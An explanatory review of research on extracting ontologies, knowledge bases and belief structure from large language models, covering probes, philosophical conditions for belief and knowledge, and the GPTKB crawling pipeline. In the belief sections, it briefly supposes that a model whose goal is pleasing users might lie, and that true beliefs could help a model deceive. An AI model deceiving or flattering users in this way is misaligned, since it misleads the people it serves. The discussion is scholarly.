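# Extracting explicit ontologies and epistemic structure from large language models

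## What an explicit ontology is, and the ways a model could have one

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, which lets it answer questions about millions of things. Its knowledge is stored in billions of numbers called weights, which nobody can read like an encyclopedia. Extraction researchers try to write that knowledge out in a form that people and other programs can inspect: facts, classes, rules, and a record of what the model treats as true, how firmly, and on what grounds.

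### Ontologies, triples and knowledge bases

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. Computer scientists borrowed the word to mean an explicit specification of the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. Gruber (2009), in *Ontology (Definition)*, lists the usual parts as classes, attributes and relationships, together with constraints that keep their use logically consistent.

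A very small ontology might have four classes: dolphin, cetacean (the group of whales, dolphins and porpoises), mammal and animal. The part that records which classes fall under which is its taxonomy. Engineers often write such facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object:

- (dolphin, subclassOf, cetacean)
- (cetacean, subclassOf, mammal)
- (mammal, subclassOf, animal)

A program can derive from these three lines that dolphins are mammals, although none of them contains that fact. Besides the taxonomy, the ontology could include a property (mammals feed their young milk) and a constraint (nothing is both a mammal and a fish). With the constraint, the program can detect that (dolphin, subclassOf, fish) contradicts the rest.

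A knowledge base is a structured, queryable collection of triples about entities, each with its own identifier. The identifiers are needed because names are ambiguous. For example, "dolphin" can mean the mammal or the mahi-mahi, a food fish, and without separate identifiers a knowledge base would mix up their facts.

Gruber adds that a program can exchange statements in an ontology's vocabulary without storing its own knowledge in those terms. A language model's answers could therefore fit the dolphin taxonomy perfectly even if nothing inside the model resembled a taxonomy.

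### Epistemic structure

Epistemic structure is the organisation of beliefs: which ones a person or system holds, how firmly, for what reasons, and which depend on which. The taxonomy classes dolphins as mammals, but it doesn't record how firmly anyone believes this, on what grounds, or which other beliefs depend on it.

In the standard logical model of belief revision, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes, removing a belief means removing enough others that it no longer follows. Someone who holds the three triples above and stops believing that dolphins are mammals must drop either (dolphin, subclassOf, cetacean) or (cetacean, subclassOf, mammal). The choice depends on entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how much they are worth keeping. Either way, "dolphins are animals" also loses its support, because it followed only from dolphins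 being mammals. Most people would still believe it, presumably because they have other grounds.

Two people can hold the same beliefs for different reasons, and a list of those beliefs would not show the difference. In a dolphin version of the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that dolphins are mammals and that dolphins nurse their young. Abe has seen a dolphin nursing, so his two beliefs are independent. Bob bases his second belief on the rule that dolphins nurse their young if and only if they are mammals. If both then learn from a source they trust that dolphins are not mammals, Abe still believes that dolphins nurse their young, but Bob concludes that they do not.

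Firmness has more than one component too. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, separate the probability a model gives a claim from how well the claim survives alongside everything else the model has not ruled out. A model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, yet also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the Oslo belief the more fragile one. Their measure of the stability of a belief P is a fraction:

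γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) ÷ (number of all x)

Here x ranges over the other statements that the model does not disbelieve, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for counting as a belief. Dies and colleagues estimated these quantities from the internal activity of 12 models. Probability alone accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject area, less stable beliefs shifted more on average under repeated challenge in conversation than more stable beliefs with matched probability.

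### How a transformer holds a fact

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector at that position. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next. After "A dolphin is a kind of", a good model gives "mammal" a far higher probability than "bicycle".

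Activations last only while the model processes a text, so whatever lets it produce the same fact tomorrow must lie in the weights, which stay fixed after training. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares certain directions in the vector space to sliders whose settings show how strongly a property is present. In Beckmann's idealized example, attention carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", an MLP combines the two into a Michael Jordan slider, and further weights in the same MLP raise the sliders for playing basketball and for the Chicago Bulls.

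The output is a weighted sum, x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where x₁, x₂, … are the slider settings and w₁, w₂, … are the rows of weights attached to them. A high setting for dolphin adds a large multiple of the dolphin row, including whatever that row contributes to mammal, sea or fish. The model learns these weights from text, and the associations they encode can be wrong.

In Beckmann's simplest case, a single weight links two concepts, but real models represent far more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons, so there is no table with an entry for dolphins. Researchers also disagree about which part of a model stores facts. On a common account, the weight matrices work as an associative memory that maps subjects to attributes. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained small transformers on artificial facts and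 found instead that the vector for each subject already contained its attributes, added together, and the MLP only picked out the one needed to answer the question. When they froze the MLP and supplied suitable vectors for entirely new facts, it still worked, so it could not have been storing the old facts. Where recall happens also depends on the architecture. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several model families and found recall concentrated in attention for models based on Qwen, whereas earlier work on GPT models had pointed to the MLPs.

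Researchers must therefore establish the facts indirectly, by questioning the model or by working on its internals. They have three main tools for working on the internals. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a property, such as "names a mammal", from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. Each item in the dictionary is called a feature, and it often corresponds to a recognisable concept. An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights to test whether behaviour changes as predicted.

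### Stated, encoded, used

Saying that a model's ontology includes "dolphins are mammals" can mean that the model produces the statement when asked, encodes it in its activations, or uses it to work out other answers. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

A model could state the fact without using it for anything else. It might reproduce the common sentence "Dolphins are mammals" while its activations group dolphins with sharks and it answers questions as if dolphins had gills. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) documents a milder version of this in models that defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but did much worse at applying the concepts they had just defined.

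The activations could also encode the fact without affecting the model's answers. For example, a probe might detect "mammal" whenever the model reads "dolphin", yet the model answers "fish", and erasing what the probe detects changes nothing. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a high probe score shows only that the information is available. The clearest demonstration comes from transformers that process strings of nested brackets, where researchers can compute the right mechanism exactly. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read nesting depth, distances in the nesting structure, and which open bracket was next to close. Erasing depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but cutting the attention link to that open bracket severely reduced it.

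The same gap appears in ordinary language models and for class membership itself. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovered parent classes from the activations of four models, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions that carried the parent class often only weakly affected the words the model predicted. Researchers can't close the gap by inspecting the probe more closely, either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truth probe down into features and found that the features best aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drive the model's answers, which they could identify only by intervening.

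A model could also use a category that probes can't detect and that it can't state correctly. For example, it might use an internal grouping that no probe for "mammal" detects to correctly infer that dolphins breathe air, yet give the wrong class when asked outright. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports something close to this in image models that count objects. Swapping certain activations in the middle layers flipped the predicted count, although probes found little information about the count there.

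A model can infer properties correctly without relying on class membership alone. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) studied inheritance from a category to its members with a made-up property, "daxable", so that the models could not use remembered facts. If mammals are daxable, dolphins should be too. The models drew on both class membership and similarity, and the parts of the activations responsible for the inference reflected both. A correct answer about dolphins and whales is therefore weak evidence that a model used class membership, since the two are similar as well as related. Dolphins and sharks make a better test because they look alike but belong to different classes.

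### Implicit and explicit knowledge

Recent papers put the boundary between implicit and explicit knowledge in different places. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases the distinction on the medium that holds the knowledge. Knowledge is explicit when it exists apart from whatever produced it and others can read, cite and revise it directly. It is implicit when it exists only in a model's parameters or activations. The term "explicit ontology" uses "explicit" in this sense. The paper also proposes that each explicit item carry its conditions, provenance and status. A full record for the dolphin triple would note that it concerns the mammal and not the mahi-mahi, which model produced it, and whether anyone has checked it.

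Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, draw the line inside the model's abilities. They call knowledge explicit if one can get it quickly and reliably by sampling answers to well-chosen prompts, and implicit if any algorithm with access to the model's probabilities can compute it within a fixed budget. Explicit knowledge is then a subset of implicit knowledge. One of their examples tests a statement s, such as "dolphins are mammals", without asking the model anything:

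Δ(s) = log P(s | "The following statement is true:") − log P(s | "The following statement is false:")

A positive Δ counts as "true". Sampling could estimate the same probabilities, but a text with probability p takes about 1/p samples to appear once, and p shrinks rapidly as the text gets longer.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between the knowledge found in a model's activations and the knowledge reflected in its output probabilities. It paired correct answers with incorrect ones and scored knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher. Answers were ranked once by the model's output probabilities and once by a probe on its activations. Across three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe did better by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right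 answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The probe was trained on labelled answers to other questions, so the result shows that the information was present in the activations, but not that the model acts on it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reached a related conclusion from behaviour alone, which let them test much stronger models. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually complete it in at least one context resembling its training text (a looser test than finding it in the activations), and as known if the model could usually answer all four questions about it (two phrasings in each direction). GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but failed to recall 25–33% of them without writing out intermediate reasoning. Extracting facts with one direct question each is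 therefore likely to miss a good part of what such a model encodes.

### Fidelity, truth and validity under intervention

What counts as a successful extraction depends on its purpose. An auditor who wants to know what a model believes needs fidelity, a close match between the extracted structure and what the model holds. If a model treats dolphins as fish, a faithful extraction contains the triple (dolphin, subclassOf, fish). Deleting that triple because it is false would hide the model's error from the auditor.

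Builders of knowledge bases care about truth instead. Fathallah, Das and colleagues note in *From GPT to Mistral* that making an ontology by hand takes experts and a great deal of labour. Models offer a cheap substitute. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) reports that one early run produced 101 million triples from GPT-4o-mini in 27 hours for $3,500. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) spent $14,000 on 100 million triples from the larger GPT-4.1. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) describe in *GPTKB Studio* an open-source tool that lets users start such a run from a web browser, with a topic and model of their choice.

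Checking extracted triples against outside evidence measures whether they are true, but not whether they faithfully represent what the model holds. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) built a knowledge base of 38.4 million triples from a language model alone. They had people compare 200 of the triples with evidence from the web and found that 94.5% were true and 2.0% false. Some false triples may reflect what the model holds, while others may come from the extraction. In a separate check on names that the procedure had merged as synonyms, 9% of the merges were wrong, and a wrong merge can attach one thing's facts to another. Before attributing a false triple to the model, one therefore has to establish that the extraction did not introduce it.

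Correcting a model, or predicting how it will behave after a change, requires an extracted structure that is valid under intervention. Suppose the structure shows that the model's answer about dolphin milk depends on the class mammal. Breaking the link between dolphin and mammal inside the model should then change the answer about milk without changing the answer about where dolphins live. If the milk answer does not change, the structure may still be true, and may match everything the model states, but it is wrong about what that answer depends on.

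## What would count as belief or knowledge in a language model

Most engineers would be satisfied with an extracted structure that correctly predicts how a model behaves after a change. Whether the model also believes what the structure contains depends on what belief requires.

### Why the usual ways of measuring belief fail

Economists can find out how strongly a person believes a claim by paying for accurate forecasts. Under one such scheme, the Brier score, someone who announces a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person whose real degree of belief is p then expects to earn

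p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

This is greatest when x = p, so people expect to earn the most by answering honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the method doesn't work for language models, which can't receive the money and may not want it. But researchers can read every activation in a model, change any of them, and restart the model from exactly the same state, which they can't do with a person.

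Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and that the model then uses to generate text. They set four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They think it would not be very helpful to say that a model has beliefs if nothing in it comes close to meeting these conditions.

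### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Accuracy means that the tags are mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. A direction in the activations that takes a high value for every sentence about sea animals would fail this test, because its value is as high for "Dolphins are fish" as for "Dolphins are mammals". Herrmann and Levinstein require truth and not just reasonableness because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well. They also note that it is hard to work out which falsehoods a model should reasonably have picked up from the internet.

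Researchers can check a probe's accuracy only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A probe can detect one of these properties instead of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes with over 80% accuracy on common facts were only 40–60% accurate once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

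Coherence requires the tags to obey logic and probability, to stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and to extend to combinations of sentences. A representation that gives "Dolphins are mammals" a probability of 0.9 and "Dolphins are not mammals" a probability of 0.7 fails, because the two should add up to 1. Unlike accuracy, coherence can be tested without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should still add up to 1. Because the test doesn't check the answers, coherence is too weak by itself. A representation of what is true in an imaginary world where dolphins are fish could also pass.

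Uniformity requires the tag to have the same meaning in every subject area. If a high value means "true" for sentences about cities and "false" for sentences about plants, the representation fails this condition, even though someone who knew about the reversal could read it without error. This matters in practice because researchers want to develop a probe where they know the answers and then apply it where they don't. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth in a more piecemeal way and still have beliefs in some sense. Uniformity is also not enough to identify belief, since a representation of how familiar a claim is from training could work the same way for cities, plants and arithmetic.

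Use requires the model to rely on the tag when it writes. Probes could read nesting depth in transformers that process brackets, but erasing it made almost no difference, so it would fail this requirement. For belief, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain. The researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the belief.

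Many representations that are not beliefs also pass the test of use. For example, a model's representation of whether a noun is plural helps determine whether it writes "is" or "are" next. Use is also the hardest condition to test, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. True beliefs can help a model deceive as well as inform, but it will write very different things in each case.

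Meeting all four conditions would rule out most of these impostors, but perhaps not a representation of what a well-informed author would assert. Such a representation would be accurate, largely coherent, much the same across subjects and very useful for predicting text. One could tell it apart from the model's own belief only where well-informed authors are wrong and the model has evidence that they are. This might not matter to Herrmann and Levinstein, who ask only whether a representation can fruitfully play the role of belief, but it should matter to someone who wants to know what a model itself thinks about a disputed question, where the two could differ.

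### Five definitions of knowledge

Most philosophers require more for knowledge than for belief, but they disagree about what. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. It also reports a survey of 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, on how far they agreed with an informal version of each definition.

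| Definition | A model knows a claim if… | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | the claim is true and the model believes it as part of a coherent system | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | the claim is true, the model believes it, and the belief has a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | the model's store of knowledge includes the claim | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
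| Intellectual virtue | the claim is true and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | the model believes the claim, and this leads to correct predictions about relevant matters | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The virtue definition deals with a well-known problem for justified true belief. Someone sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. By chance there is one, hidden from view. The belief is true and the person has a reason for it, but most philosophers would not call it knowledge. Similarly, a model might give a correct answer by guessing. Fierro and colleagues suggest that researchers may be able to exclude such cases if they learn to distinguish the mechanism for recalling facts from the one for guessing them.

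Researchers have often counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly fills in a blank, as in "The capital of Germany is __". According to Fierro and colleagues, such tests loosely follow the true-belief or prediction definition, but usually don't check whether related beliefs fit together. The tests also don't measure knowledge under either of the two most widely supported definitions, justification and virtue.

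Philosophers and computer scientists also disagreed about language models. Of the philosophers, 54% said that models did not know anything at the time and 11% said that they did. Among computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. When asked about models in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said that they could know things. The respondents were volunteers, recruited largely through mailing lists. They answered before today's models existed, so their answers are better evidence of how the two professions use the word "know" than of what current models can do.

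### One model, two verdicts

The true-belief definition sounds undemanding, but its notion of belief is strict. A model believes p in the required sense only if:

1. it has high confidence in p, compared with the alternatives;
2. it believes every q that follows from p;
3. it believes no q that implies that p is false.

Fierro and colleagues applied this definition to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and the claim "Platypuses are mammals". The model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur, which follows from their being mammals. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. These answers break the third requirement, so by this definition the model did not know that platypuses are mammals.

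Fierro and colleagues then asked the same model to explain its answer step by step. It listed features of mammals, such as fur and milk, matched them to the platypus, and added that platypuses are monotremes, a group of mammals that lay eggs. They judged this an adequate justification and concluded that the model did know the claim, in the sense of justified true belief. The model also counted as knowing the claim under the prediction definition, which tolerates some error, because the rule that mammals don't lay eggs is usually correct.

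Both verdicts are open to challenge. A zoologist who knows about the platypus might still say "mammals don't lay eggs", just as people say that birds fly. The model contradicted itself only if the rule was meant to have no exceptions. No person could meet the second requirement, since everyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe all the theorems that follow from them. The model produced its justification on request, which shows that it can give good reasons for the claim, but not that its belief is based on them.

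### The case for belief

Cappelen and Dever (2025) take the most affirmative position in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from its observable behaviour, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and argue that it has beliefs and desires. Sceptics can reject this starting point by saying that ChatGPT produces text which people use as answers, and that answering in the full sense requires a mind.

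Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, work in the opposite direction. They collect conditions from the main philosophical theories of mental representation and argue that language models meet each one:

- Internal states carry information about the world. In a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, probes could read off the position on the board.
- Those states affect behaviour. Editing the encoded position changed the moves that the model predicted.
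- They take part in something like everyday reasoning. When GPT-4 judged whether an object counted as a mop, its physical form and how someone handled it mattered more than why someone had made it, as they do for people.
- Their structure mirrors what they represent. After seeing numerical colour codes for reds only, GPT-3 could go on to match codes with names for blues.
- A selection process produced them. Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, rather as natural selection keeps useful traits.

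This evidence comes from several systems, some of them tiny, and two of the items are purely behavioural. It gives good reason to think that language models can represent things, but doesn't show that any one representation in a large model meets all five conditions.

Goldstein and Levinstein note that nearly every theory of belief requires dispositions to act as well as representations. They reach no verdict on whether language models have such dispositions. As evidence that they do, they cite coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test programs, and revise their plans when something fails. But users set these agents' goals, and the agents Goldstein and Levinstein describe start each session with no memory of the last. They consider instability the most serious problem, because a slight change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently.

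They offer two possible replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its shifting answers may be lies. If the first reply is right, anyone who extracts beliefs by asking thousands of separate questions might be collecting answers from thousands of different believers. The second is risky without independent evidence of what the model believes, because it could be used to explain away any inconsistency.

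### Knowing how to answer and knowing about the world

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, grant that language models have instrumental knowledge but leave open whether they have worldly knowledge. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to work out what task a prompt sets and give suitable, mostly true answers. Worldly knowledge requires a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of real objects and processes and how they affect one another. On their account, people use a mental model of how objects move to know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball.

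Yildirim and Paul put this question to GPT-4 ten times, and it gave the right answer every time. They then asked about a sphere and a cube. In eight out of ten attempts, GPT-4 said that balancing the cube on the sphere was easier. The physics had not changed, so a model that simulated it should have got both versions right. They suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the two phrases were, based on patterns in its training text, which works less well for rarer wordings. One pair of prompts to a model from 2023 is weak evidence, but the design is useful because changing the words while keeping the situation the same separates knowledge of the situation from knowledge of the phrase.

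Yildirim and Paul expect worldly knowledge to come in degrees. An accurate world model takes a lot of resources, and a rough one is enough to predict most text. Training would then produce detailed knowledge only where frequent tasks require it. If so, an ontology extracted from a model might be a good guide to its reasoning in some subjects but not others.

Goldstein and Levinstein summarise a framework by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz that also divides the question into degrees, with three levels of understanding and different internal evidence for each. A model has conceptual understanding if it has formed features for things such as dolphins or cities. It understands the state of the world if it tracks factual connections between those features. It has principled understanding if it has found a compact mechanism that connects many facts and replaces memorisation.

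An experiment on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, shows what principled understanding might look like. A small transformer first learned its training examples perfectly but did badly on new ones. After much more training, it placed the numbers on a circle and added by moving around it, and it then answered new problems correctly. The equivalent for a taxonomy would be a single mechanism that passes on properties from any class to its members, instead of a separate memory for each animal.

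### The case against

In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reply to Yildirim and Paul that a language model is a tool, like a map or an abacus. A map can help people find their way home without knowing the way. They also deny that prediction can turn into an understanding of causes. Someone who sees coloured lights on a wall in the order green, yellow, red can learn to predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces them, or what would make them stop. They argue that people learn about causes by acting in the world and making differences that matter to them, and that language models cannot know anything because they do not do this.

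A milder position uses the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge. Animal knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable ability. Reflective knowledge also requires some understanding of where the belief came from and why it is trustworthy. A model that reliably classifies dolphins as mammals might have animal knowledge that they are. If someone asks why they are mammals, its answer will mention milk and lungs, but the model has no evident access to the training texts or internal steps that produced its classification. Not all human knowledge is reflective either. Few adults remember how they learned that dolphins are mammals, although they can usually say whether they are sure, and why.

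Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that models complete patterns and do not judge. They describe text generation as a walk through a network of linguistic transitions. They list seven ways it differs from human judgement: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and value. Models start from text cut into tokens, while people start from perception, take in whole situations, and have lives, purposes and something at stake.

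### Which premises could evidence overturn?

Describing text generation as a walk does not by itself count against belief. The description fits any system that chooses each token according to probabilities, even one that computes them by consulting an internal record of what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the related argument that models can't track truth because they learn only to predict text. They argue that a system's goal doesn't determine its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still came to track the truth about many things. Whether models do so depends on their internals.

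Of the seven differences, causal reasoning and metacognition are the easiest to test. Parsing concerns the form of a model's text input and doesn't settle how later layers process it. Grounding and experience depend more on definitions. If judgement requires a body and a past, a text-only model can't judge, whatever a probe finds. If an indirect connection to the world is enough, such a model might be able to judge. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this writing shapes the model. They add that many newer models also take in images.

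Goddu and colleagues combine both kinds of premise. Their claim that a tool can't know anything would stand even if researchers found a representation that met all of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. But a guide dog also serves human purposes, and it knows the way home. The relevant difference must be that the dog has purposes of its own, and calling an artificial system a tool doesn't settle whether it could have any. The claim about causes is more open to evidence. Observation alone often can't distinguish causes from correlations, but training text also contains many reports of what happened when people intervened, and coding agents change programs and see the results. Researchers can test whether that is enough by asking models about interventions that no text describes.

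Arguments that language models have knowledge also rely on premises of this kind. Yildirim and Paul define instrumental knowledge by abilities, so a capable model has it regardless of its internal workings. A sceptic can accept all their evidence and object only to calling these abilities "knowledge".

According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the philosopher Grace Helton holds that believers must be able to revise their beliefs in response to strong evidence. A model's weights don't change after training, but the model can take account of new information within a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that, even if Helton is right, the activations could still hold beliefs, though the fixed weights would hold only unchanging representations. A knowledge base extracted from the weights would then list what the model is disposed to believe at the start of a conversation.

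### Questions for experiments

Definitions alone decide some of these disputes. The rest turn on questions that researchers can investigate:

- Does a probe for truth still work on negations, combinations of sentences and subjects that played no part in its training?
- When truth and common opinion differ, which of them does the representation follow?
- If researchers change the representation of a claim, does the model only switch its verdict from "true" to "false", or does it also change the advice and inferences that depend on the claim?
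- Do a model's answers stay the same when someone rewords the question, gives the model a different role or starts a new conversation?
- When a model gives up a belief, does it also give up the beliefs that rested on it, and keep those with independent support?
- Can internal evidence distinguish a fact that the model recalls from a lucky guess?
- When a model gives reasons for an answer, does removing those reasons change the answer or the model's confidence in it?

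## Building a knowledge base by questioning the model

Researchers can question a model systematically without access to its activations, so they can study even commercial models whose weights are secret. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to LAMA, a test that Fabio Petroni and colleagues published in 2019. LAMA turned about 50,000 known facts into sentences with a blank for the model to fill in. Such a test can only find knowledge that its designers thought to ask about, a problem known as availability bias. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with LMCRAWL. Starting from one entity, it asked the model which relations applied to that entity, asked for the objects of each relation, and then did the same for those objects. It went two steps from each starting entity and collected fewer than 100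 triples.

### The GPTKB procedure

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, scaled this up to millions of entities. They call the process materialization, because it writes out knowledge that had existed only in a model's weights. Their procedure, GPTKB, has five steps:

1. Choose a starting entity, or seed. Hu and colleagues used Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who imagined something like hyperlinks in 1945. The choice hardly matters, because the crawl soon reaches well-connected entities. MIT is one step from Bush, Alan Turing two and Kyoto three.
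2. Ask the model for everything it knows about the entity, as triples. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 triples or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for obscure ones. It asks for at least one instanceOf triple, which gives the entity's class, and tells the model to return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject.
3. Ask the model which objects in those triples are named entities, such as MIT, and which are literals, such as dates and descriptions. Early versions without a good filter wandered off into translations and facts about words.
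4. Treat each new named entity as a subject and repeat steps 2 and 3, finishing one layer of entities before starting the next.
5. Consolidate the results by merging different names for the same relation, class or person.

The last step is necessary because a model doesn't keep to one vocabulary. GPT-4o-mini, the first model that Hu and colleagues crawled, used 788,000 relation names, including "instanceOf", "InstanceOf" and "isA". The program sorts the names by frequency and compares each name r with all the more frequent ones. It merges r into the most similar of these if their similarity, computed from vectors that represent the names, exceeds a threshold:

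threshold(r) = 1.4 × log f(r) ÷ log f(m), but at least 0.75 and at most 0.95

Here f is the number of times a name occurs and m is the most frequent name. If m occurs three million times, a name that occurs 10,000 times needs a similarity above 0.86 to be merged, while one that occurs 100 times needs only 0.75. Rare names therefore merge more easily, which removes clutter but also causes mistakes. This step left 567,000 relations, and a similar one reduced 103,000 classes to 4,715.

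To arrange the classes, the program prompts the model to name a few top-level categories and then sort the classes into them, starting with the most general. A second model classified 64% of the resulting links between a class and its parent as correct.

### Munich the city and *Munich* the film

The original GPTKB identified things by their names, so it could not separate the city of Munich from Steven Spielberg's 2005 film *Munich*. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, solved this in GPTKB 2.0 by giving every entity, relation and class an identifier, a label, a short description and a list of aliases:

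| Identifier | Label | Description | Aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| E21335 | Munich | capital of Bavaria, Germany | München |
| E854833 | Munich | historical drama film from 2005 | none |

Triples refer to the identifiers, and two entities can share a label as long as their descriptions differ. Suppose the knowledge base already contains the city but not the film. The crawl reaches the French actor Mathieu Amalric, and the model returns (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich). The program then does the following:

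1. It finds the five existing entities whose labels are most similar to "Munich" and shows a model their labels and descriptions, together with the new triple. The model can choose one of the five, "none of the above" or "unsure". A city is not an actor's notable work, so it should choose "none of the above".
2. It has a model write a one-sentence description of the new entity. The triple gives enough context to identify the film.
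3. It searches again, but only among entities labelled exactly "Munich", and picks out those with the most similar descriptions. A model compares them with the new description. If none of them is the film, the program creates a new identifier.

Given the triple (Europe, hasMajorCity, Munich), the first round would have found the city and stopped. When the crawl later asks about the film, the prompt includes the description so that the model lists facts about the film rather than Bavaria.

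The second round matters most for very common names. GPTKB 2.0 contains 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law", too many to show a model at once. Hu and colleagues also built a smaller knowledge base without the second round. They checked 100 cases where a name had been matched to an existing entity, and in 22 of them they found further duplicates of that entity. A similar check of the full version found duplicates for 5 of 100 entities.

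Disambiguation makes the facts noticeably more accurate. A version that relied on names alone listed 365 members of the eurozone. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, still more than the actual 21, partly because it does not reliably separate countries from their governments.

In GPTKB 2.0, GPT-5.1 generated the triples and descriptions, but the cheaper GPT-5-mini determined which objects were entities and which entities were the same. The grouping of GPT-5.1's statements by entity therefore depends on GPT-5-mini.

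### Three large runs and a public tool

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model questioned | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Sampled triples judged true by a model | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |

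Hu and colleagues estimate that the first knowledge base cost about a hundredth of a cent per correct triple, compared with an earlier estimate of $2 to $6 for projects where people enter the facts.

The rising accuracy is partly due to changes in how the researchers checked it. For the first two runs, a model compared each triple with a few search results. It rated 61% of GPT-4o-mini's triples plausible but not confirmed, and 7% false. For GPTKB 2.0, the judging model could write its own searches and was also given a description of the triple's subject. When Hu and colleagues withheld the description, the share of triples judged true fell from 92.8% to 80.0%, not far above the figure for GPT-4.1. Including the description is reasonable because it identifies which Munich a triple is about. But a language model wrote the description, which could make that model's other statements look better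 supported than they are. Human checkers also found high accuracy. One researcher rated 94.5% of a sample of triples true, and a second, who checked half of that sample, rated 90% true.

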